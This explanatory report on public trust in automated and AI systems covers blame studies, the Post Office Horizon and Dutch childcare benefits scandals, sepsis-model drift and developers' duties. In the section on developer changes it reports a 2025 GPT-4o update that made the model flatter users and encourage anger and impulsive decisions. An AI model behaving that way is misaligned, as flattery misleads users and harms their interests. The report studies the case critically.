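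Carro and Lagnado also suggest that adding a human participant changes people's judgments of the other humans only, but their final experiment counts against this. It added no developer or other human, but it described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame still fell to 28. Any extra detail about what caused the harm might make the user seem less important.

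### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

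A nurse who responds to the Deterioration Index could be in this position, because most of its alerts are false alarms. If the nurse ignored a warning and the patient died, an investigator would easily find the alert and the nurse's failure to answer it. Finding out how many earlier alerts had been false and who had chosen the threshold would take more work. The hospital might truthfully say that a human always makes the final decision, but that would exaggerate how much control the nurse had.

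Nguyen and colleagues relate blame leakage to Elish's idea of moral crumple zones, and their results give it some support, since blame leaked to the user slightly more often than to the victim. But when Carro and Lagnado described a careless developer and an AI that chose to break the law, participants blamed the user least of the three parties. So people do not always blame the nearest human, at least when they know what everyone else did. After a real failure, the nearest human's actions are often known first, and the developer's may come out only if an investigator has the power to demand records. Moral crumple zones may therefore result as much from missing information as from prejudice in favour of machines. The information can stay missing for years, and some institutions have prosecuted people for losses that existed only in faulty software.

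### When one failure damages trust in other systems

When one AI system fails, people may also lose trust in others, an effect known as *spillover*. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023), reports 13 studies of this effect with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake that either an AI system or a person had made in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits. They generalised the mistake from one AI system to another more than from one person to another.

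Longoni and her colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all much alike, whereas people vary, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms. They warn that if governments introduce faulty AI too early, they could damage trust in the public institutions it was meant to improve.

Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis found a similar pattern with immoral behaviour in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, people thought worse of other assistants of the same kind after one behaved immorally, and the effect was about the same for chatbots as for humans. In the second, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. The assistant's conduct then affected opinions of its group only when it was described as an AI. These experiments measured moral judgements, such as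 whether AIs tend to act immorally, so they bear on trust only indirectly.

Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes reasonable. If the Deterioration Index fails at one hospital, others that use it have good reason to check their own results. Many AI assistants with different names run on the same underlying model and may share its faults. But a failure in one developer's model is weak evidence about an unrelated model from another developer. Most people do not know which systems share a model or developer, so they cannot easily tell when generalising is reasonable. Publishing which model each product uses would help them.

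Spillover also weakens the incentive to be careful. If people respond to a careless developer's failures by distrusting the whole industry, that developer suffers only part of the damage, and careful developers lose trust through no fault of their own. Careful developers therefore have a reason to support rules that bind their competitors. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar interest in one another's safety, since a crash may put passengers off flying altogether.

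### What attitudes say about the three views

Many people say they trust AI, and some blame it when things go wrong. These responses fit the view that people can trust a system itself, but they don't establish that view. Someone who tells NORC that they trust information from AI may mean only that it is usually accurate. Researchers could test the distinction between trust and reliance more directly by asking whether people feel betrayed or just let down when a system fails them, and whether those feelings change when they learn what its developer did.

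The view that only people and organisations can be trusted gets its best support from how strongly participants blamed a developer once they knew about it. The mock jurors who blamed the AI are less of a problem for this view than they may seem, because philosophers who hold it accept that people blame machines and argue that those people are mistaken. A poll of how many people blame machines can't settle whether they are right to do so.

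The evidence for the institutional view is mixed. The Chinese survey suggests that trust in a government can extend to the AI it oversees. In the US, chatbot use has grown even though most people doubt that the government can regulate AI, but this does not refute the view, because use is a poor measure of trust. Knowles and Richards would say that Americans are right to lack confidence until they see the rules enforced. The swing between the parties is a bigger problem for their view, because it suggests that visible enforcement might reassure only supporters of the party in power.

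Surveys measure only people's attitudes, so they cannot show whether people trust the right party. Judging whether 59% of Americans are right to doubt AI companies requires examining the companies. Surveys also miss the views of some people with a lot at stake, such as patients who do not know that a model is scoring them.

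## When institutions believed the computer over the people it accused

Trust in a computer can do serious harm when an institution believes its output over a person's word. In Britain, the Post Office used figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute people who ran its branches for losses that had often never happened. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded ruinous repayments from them, and it used a self-learning model to help choose which families its staff examined. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, but the people accused on its evidence could check very little of it, just as patients can check very little of a hospital's AI model.

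### How a software fault became a debt

Subpostmasters run local post offices under contract, often alongside a shop. The Post Office began installing Horizon in their branches in 1999. Fujitsu and a company it later absorbed built the system, and Fujitsu ran it.

Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted what was there and entered the totals. If the totals were lower than Horizon's figures, the branch had a shortfall. A software fault that raised Horizon's figures could produce the same shortfall as a theft of cash.

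The *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), by the High Court judge Peter Fraser, describes an example from 2015. A subpostmaster was moving £8,000 in cash from a main branch to an "outreach" branch, a part-time service such as one run from a van or village hall. After a forced log-out, a screen that should have closed stayed open with its Enter key still working. The subpostmaster pressed the key three more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It now showed a transfer of £32,000, so £24,000 that had never existed appeared to be missing.

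Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases of this fault, known as the Dalmellington bug, over about five years. The Post Office's barrister argued that an outsider could not have told the bug from a person entering the same delivery twice by mistake. Fraser thought this helped the subpostmasters' case, because it meant the fault left no visible sign. The known errors were corrected, and he found no evidence that anyone ended up losing money because of the bug. The bug is good evidence that a software fault could look like carelessness, but it doesn't show how many people such faults ruined.

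One bug made a discrepancy vanish from the branch's screen while it remained in the central accounts, so the subpostmaster did not know it was there. Another brought back figures from the previous year's accounts, which left one branch about £9,800 short. The two sides' experts listed 29 alleged bugs, which *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates between 1999 and 2018. Fraser accepted 25 as bugs and found evidence that 22 had had a lasting effect on branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence for 12.

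### Why subpostmasters could not prove it

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the main judgment, explains why a subpostmaster who suspected Horizon was wrong could do little about it. Branches could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days at first, and later for 60. They could print the logs on a till roll, but for a busy branch the printout was extremely long. Only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys someone had pressed. The Post Office could request that data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests.

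Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall. A Fujitsu witness said the company had left it out deliberately. Subpostmasters could pay the money or accept the debt, and the Post Office later argued that accounts completed in this way were legally settled. Fraser replied that nobody can be criticised for accepting a figure when they have no choice.

Fujitsu's staff could also remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu disputed this until shortly before the trial, when its witnesses accepted the account of a former employee, Richard Roll. Staff used the most powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Nobody can say what they did each time, because before July 2015 the logs recorded at most when a user logged on and off.

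This undermines an assumption behind the accusations, that only people in the branch could have made the entries. It does not show that Fujitsu's staff altered accounts to make subpostmasters look guilty.

A good reputation did not help either. For years the Post Office had trusted one of the trial witnesses, a subpostmaster named Mr Latif, to train others. When he described following the correct procedure and getting a wrong result, the Post Office simply asserted that this could not have happened. Fraser called its attitude the modern equivalent of insisting that the earth is flat.

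### What Fujitsu and Post Office staff knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false gains and losses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness troubled by his findings* reports that one of them, the former development manager David McDonnell, told the inquiry the team building the counter software included unqualified staff and was the "joke of the building".

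Fujitsu's support staff were franker with each other than the company was in public. In February 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that a fault in transferring cash "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser concluded that the fault, known as the Callendar Square bug, had affected branches since 2000, and he saw no sign that anyone had told subpostmasters about it. Staff sometimes debated whether to tell even the Post Office. When they found in 2011 that too many of them had unrestricted access to branch data, they noted that the Post Office did not know.

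The support records were not always reliable. Staff sometimes closed a case under a code that blamed the user even when the notes ruled out a mistake by the branch. Counting the codes later would therefore have understated how often Horizon was at fault.

It is harder to establish what the Post Office knew, because it depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults and Fujitsu did not always give it accurate information. But Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses, and he says the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He left the evidence for this to later volumes. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report, and describes even that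 as unlikely.

Some documents from the 2019 trial already support him. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's claims about the Dalmellington bug. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review but told staff to "stand down" later that day. The Post Office blacked out the reason in the copy it gave the court. That month its board approved a strategy that described its IT as unfit for purpose, while its solicitors wrote to the subpostmasters that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches.

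### From shortfall to conviction

In England and Wales, the Post Office brought its own prosecutions from 2000 until the autumn of 2013, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided whom to charge. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland relied on Horizon data too. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, prosecutors in these cases reasoned that the data proved money was missing and that only theft, fraud or false accounting by the accused could explain the loss. Each time, they stated or implied that the data were wholly reliable.

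Sources differ slightly on how many people were prosecuted and convicted. BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* gives about 1,000 people prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* gives about 1,000 convicted, plus another 50 to 60 who were prosecuted but not convicted. The inquiry says only that courts wrongly convicted "many hundreds" and acquitted perhaps 7.5% of those charged. Far more people never went to court but had to cover false losses with their own money. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025.

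The Post Office's main defence of Horizon was that it nearly always worked. Its barrister suggested at the trial that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser rejected this on the evidence, but the argument would be poor even if Horizon had been very accurate, because the Post Office prosecuted people who had shortfalls, not people chosen at random.

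Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, making 144,000 balances, and a software fault creates a large false shortfall in 1 balance in 5,000. If theft creates a real one equally often, there will be about 29 of each. The software creates no false shortfall in 99.98% of balances, yet half the people with large shortfalls are innocent. These figures are invented, and real shortfalls also come from honest mistakes, but the example shows why a court needs to know how often a shortfall is false rather than how often the system works.

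### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made it easier to convict people on Horizon's figures. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had allowed a computer-produced document as evidence only if someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the contents.

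In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have instead applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule, sums it up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

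Section 69 required the prosecutor to raise the question of whether the computer was reliable and prove that it was, whereas under the presumption, the defendant has to raise it. If the defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecutor must then prove that it was.

Subpostmasters needed specific evidence even to show that the computer "may not have been working". The best evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, which most of them had no reason to know existed. The claimants in the 2019 case had lawyers and a computer expert, but Fujitsu still did not hand over about 5,000 more entries from its log of known errors until that September, months after the trial had ended.

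There is a serious case for keeping the presumption. Courts hear many routine cases that depend on computers, such as driving offences, and could not bring in an engineer for each one. The UK government points out that section 69, if restored as it stood, might now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, which are important evidence in rape cases. Defendants could then delay a trial by challenging the reliability of a phone that nobody seriously doubts. The Law Commission had thought that section 69 missed the main causes of error anyway, because most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry.

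The Dalmellington bug is a counterexample to that last claim, since it was neither obvious nor a typing error. But section 69 might not have protected subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could vouch for them. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have done the same for Horizon.

The practical arguments for the presumption are much stronger for simple devices that many organisations use and test than for a complicated system whose owner is also the accuser. The government's proposed reform roughly follows this distinction. It would cover evidence that software generates, including accounts, fraud alerts and AI output, but not evidence that a device only records, such as a photograph. The distinction is imprecise, because the government counts breathalyser readings as recorded even though a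 breathalyser also has to calculate its result.

A narrower reform would keep the presumption but require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults, and a list of who can alter its data, before relying on it. This would add little work in cases involving photographs and text messages. In the Horizon cases, such a rule could have let the defence see Chambers's remark about a fault that had been around for years.

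The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses but did not commit to any particular reform. The Starmer administration, which had issued the call, ended in 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later, so even honest families often have to pay some of it back. In 2013 Dutch news media reported that gangs had claimed benefits for people who really lived in Bulgaria. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud.

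The team also treated an agency's customers as suspects. In 2014, while investigating an agency in Eindhoven, the authority stopped the allowance of more than 200 families before establishing that they had done anything wrong. Many sent in their paperwork but got no explanation of what was missing. In 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh.

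Officials made the consequences far worse by reading the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare fees were entitled to nothing. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could document only €1,500 of their own €2,000. The authority would demand back the whole €10,000 rather than reduce the allowance to match the missing €500. It also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from the usual instalment plans. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some parents lost custody of their children.

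The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

### What the model did

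From 2013 the tax authority also used a *risk classification model*, which was separate from the neighbourhood welfare-fraud system that Laux and colleagues mention. It scored applications on how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and it learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why an application had scored highly.

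The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It found the same of officials' own use of nationality to look for organised fraud, so the discrimination came from officials as well as the model.

Officials, not the model, stopped allowances, decided that parents had committed fraud and calculated debts, under a rule that judges had approved. In the Eindhoven case, they started from suspicion of the agency rather than from the families' scores. Much of the scandal would therefore have happened even with the model switched off. A proportionate reading of the law would have prevented many of the worst debts, even with the model running.

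But the model did affect who suffered. Suppose half of all families, whatever their nationality, have a gap in their paperwork, and officials check 2% of Dutch applicants and 6% of foreign applicants. Then 1% of Dutch families and 3% of foreign families lose their whole allowance, although both groups behaved the same way. If the model is then trained on those results without allowing for who was checked, its data will show more errors among foreign applicants, and it may select them for checks again.

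The Dutch case differs from Horizon, whose figures were sometimes false. Many Dutch parents really did have a missing receipt or a wrong form. The injustice lay in whom officials chose to examine and how they treated small errors, so a perfectly accurate model could have put just as many families into debt.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he suggested that certainty about a technology follows a pattern he called the *certainty trough*. The trough is a dip in the middle of a graph that plots people's uncertainty against their distance from the technical work. The engineers who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know how many assumptions it rests on. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are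 very uncertain. The people in between, who use or promote the technology but didn't build it, have the fewest doubts.

At first sight, Horizon fits the pattern well. Fujitsu's support staff recorded bugs every week, subpostmasters complained about the system almost from the start, and Post Office managers called it robust. The managers were committed to Horizon but could not investigate it themselves, and MacKenzie would expect people in that position to be the most certain.

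The trough fits less well on closer inspection. The subpostmasters used Horizon every day and had counted the cash, so they had evidence that head office did not, and their doubts came from knowledge as much as from alienation. The trough also describes what people believe, and some of the Post Office's certainty was probably for show, which is hard to detect from outside. In November 2015 one of its senior managers, Angela van den Bogerd, listed among the lessons learned a failure "to be open and honest when issues arise". Three months earlier the Post Office had publicly denied that there was any evidence of computer faults causing losses.

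Fujitsu also complicates the pattern, because the company did not share its engineers' doubts. MacKenzie's idea explains why people in the middle may be too confident, but not why the engineers' doubts never reached them. Some Fujitsu staff chose not to pass those doubts on, much as Boeing's representatives kept what they knew about MCAS from the FAA.

The Dutch case is a weaker test of MacKenzie's pattern because little is publicly known about how sure the builders were of their model. Officials were certain mainly that the parents were cheating and that the law left them no choice, and neither belief came from the model. But in March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The part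 of MacKenzie's pattern that best fits both countries is that people with the power to stop did not act on the doubts of people who knew the details.

### Who could have checked, and what broke the trust

| | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the institution believed | Fujitsu and Horizon's figures | Its own fraud investigators |
| Whom it disbelieved | Subpostmasters who had counted the cash | Parents who had sent in their paperwork |
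| Who could have checked | Fujitsu, from its error records; the Post Office and the courts, by demanding them | The tax authority, from its own files; the courts, by asking whether the penalty was fair |
| Who exposed the failure | About 555 claimants and a former Fujitsu employee | Parents and their lawyer, the Ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament |

In both countries the courts were meant to be an independent check, but for years they strengthened the accuser's position. The Post Office could say that it was only repeating what an outside company's system had recorded, an advantage the Dutch tax authority lacked. Subpostmasters were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they did not control. The term fits the Dutch parents less well because they were not operating any system.

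These cases pose a problem for the institutional view of trust, which holds that people who cannot assess a system should rely on rules and oversight. Both countries had courts, auditors and laws against this conduct. Ernst & Young, the Post Office's auditor, warned in 2011 about poor control over who could alter Horizon's data, and the problem continued. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that the rules were at fault, because one was a presumption that the computer was right and the other punished a small error like a large fraud. But then ordinary people subject to the rules need a way to challenge them, and in both cases a successful challenge took more than a decade from the first complaints or the first harsh court rulings.

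The 2019 trial succeeded largely because it forced Fujitsu to produce documents written when nobody expected a judge to read them. Fraser found these more useful than much of what the Post Office's witnesses told him. He also accepted the experts' view that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was far more robust than earlier versions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began from the same assumption, but after hearing from Fujitsu and current users, Williams now says it may not be wholly justified.

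It took a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, to cause a national outcry against the Post Office in January 2024, even though the facts had already been proved. Most of the convictions still stood at the time. That May, Parliament quashed hundreds of them by statute and the police set up a national investigation. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, detectives have interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. They expect to miss that date by up to five years unless the number of investigators roughly doubles.

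## Whether trust survives changes after release

Tests of an AI system show how one version performed in one setting at one time. An accurate opinion of an early version of Horizon, for example, would not have shown how reliable the later versions were. A trusted system can stop deserving that trust because the world changes, an organisation uses it in a setting where it was never tested, or the developer alters it.

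### When the patients change

Within a few weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, while the first version of Epic's sepsis model stayed the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model produced 953 alerts a day, covering 9% of patients. Three weeks after, it produced 1,363 a day, covering 21%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

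Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues blame the excess alerts on *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. In their view, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

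Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the alert counts are not enough to confirm this. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward.

Most dataset shift is harder to see. Finlayson and colleagues give the examples of a city hospital that takes over rural clinics, a new system of diagnosis codes, and a routine software update that changes the definition of a variable the model uses. Nurses who would notice alerts doubling in a few weeks may still miss a small fall in accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals monitor a model's inputs and results and make it easy for staff to report concerns.

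### When hospitals use a model where nobody tested it

Epic built the first version of the sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong and colleagues checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model scored 0.63 at ranking patients by risk, well below the figures Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

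Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to measure. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. The model had therefore not been tested on Michigan's patients or for the job Michigan wanted it to do.

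University researchers found the problem and published it three years after the model's release. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust the model to their own patients.

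In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. The first version scored from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites under a single definition of sepsis, so the site did make a large difference.

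Location still matters with the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works without that step.

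A model can keep working well for some time after local training. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of a sepsis prediction model on patients seen at a Massachusetts hospital group in early 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024. It scored 0.89 on the sepsis definition it was trained for, with no sign of decline over those months.

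Distrust can also become outdated, if a hospital rejects the second version of the Epic sepsis model because of the first version's record. People could also make the opposite mistake and trust the first version because of the second's record. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. A doctor who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" now works well needs to find out which version the hospital runs.

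### When the developer changes the system

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, so that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

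During one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

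VentureBeat (2025) reports widespread complaints from users before OpenAI withdrew the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It published a first explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May, in which it promised to announce even subtle changes and to hold back releases over behaviour problems.

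The response was quick, but the flattery was also unusually obvious. The trial results are more worrying for anyone who treats users' approval as evidence that a system deserves trust, because people may like each agreeable answer and still be worse off after weeks of them.

Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 without any decision to change how they behaved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

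- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent far more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
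- **Lost words.** A change to how Claude picks each next word exposed an older fault in the software for Google's chips. The fault sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

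Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but the fix took two more weeks to reach every service. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice, published by 9 September, that gave the dates of two faults. In its full account on 17 September, Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The detailed explanation makes this claim more believable, but a user could not have told a fault from a deliberate cut in quality.

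A similar decline followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool that made it seem less capable in March and April. One was a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, including the reasons for its choices. Another was an instruction to write shorter answers, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests could reproduce them.

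The remaining change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model thought by default, because long delays were making the tool appear frozen. It explained the change inside the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks. The company says in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim fits this change only if trading a little quality for speed does not count as degrading them, and many users evidently thought it did. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

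### How many answers it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a bookkeeper knows from long experience that an assistant sorts 95% of expenses correctly. After an update, she wants to know whether this has fallen to 90%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If *p* is the old accuracy and *q* the new one, the number of answers she has to check is roughly:

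*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the calculation is (0.359 + 0.252) / 0.05 = 12.2, and squaring 12.2 gives about 150 answers. She would expect 7 or 8 errors among them before the fall and 15 after it. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the number of errors, but she would need to check about 800 answers because errors are so rare.

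The same formula shows why a fault like Anthropic's misrouting could go unnoticed. Suppose 95% of answers are normally correct, but only 50% are correct when a request goes to the wrong server. Overall accuracy falls by 0.36 percentage points if this happens to 0.8% of requests, and by 7.2 points if it happens to 16%.

| Fall in accuracy | Answers to check | Time needed at five answers a day |
|---|---|---|
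| 99% to 98% | About 800 | 5 months |
| 95% to 90% | About 150 | 1 month |
| 95% to 94.64% (0.8% of requests misrouted) | About 23,000 | Nearly 13 years |
| 95% to 87.8% (16% misrouted) | About 80 | 16 days |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the bookkeeper knows the right answer each time and the old version's exact accuracy. If she had to estimate that accuracy, she would need about 340 answers from each version, and the developer may have withdrawn the old one before she thinks to check.

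Individual users' experiences can also differ greatly from the average. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server, so an unlucky user might get one bad answer after another while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Complaints from many users contain more information than one person's records, but they also include false alarms. If 1,000 people each ran the bookkeeper's test on a system that had not changed, about 50 would conclude that it had got worse. Anthropic's trouble interpreting the early complaints is therefore understandable.

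The company that maintains a system can quickly run thousands of questions through the old and new versions and detect declines too small for any single user to notice, as long as it measures the right thing. OpenAI, for example, had many tests but none for flattery. Users therefore depend on the maintainer to choose good tests, report the results honestly, and act on them. Outside evaluators could reduce this dependence by repeating a fixed set of tests after every update.

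### What developers might owe people who rely on them

A *fiduciary* duty is a legal duty to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. A trustee, for example, has to manage someone else's money for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants have such duties to people who use those assistants over long periods.

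Lange begins with three features of the relationship between developers and users. Developers have *discretionary control*, because they decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when to change it. Users are *vulnerable* to these decisions, because they cannot inspect the training or verify that the assistant serves their interests. Users' *reliance* grows with use, as they share personal information, build working habits around the assistant or become attached to it.

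These features are not enough, because employers also have discretionary control over things that matter greatly to their staff, and employment is not a fiduciary relationship. Lange adds that the developer must have undertaken to act in the user's interest. A developer can do this by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and on the user's side. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if the contract disclaims it. This offers an answer to the earlier puzzle about an assistant whose promises its developer disclaims in the terms of service, because the developer made an undertaking when it designed the assistant to invite reliance.

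A relationship that meets these conditions creates four duties. The duties are stricter for a companion app than for an office tool, but Lange thinks a general assistant would ordinarily meet the conditions once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details.

| Duty | What it requires of a developer | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests ahead of users' | Training an assistant to flatter people so that they use it more |
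| Care | To make informed decisions, and to find out what it needs to know | Never checking whether months of conversation make some users' delusions worse |
| Good faith | To use its power over the assistant only for purposes that fit what users signed up for | Overriding users' settings to make the assistant argue with them more, because the developer thinks this is good for them |
| Candour | To tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | Changing a companion's personality without saying so |

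A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her judgement was compromised. A standard that doesn't require harm suits AI updates, since users often cannot prove that a particular change harmed them.

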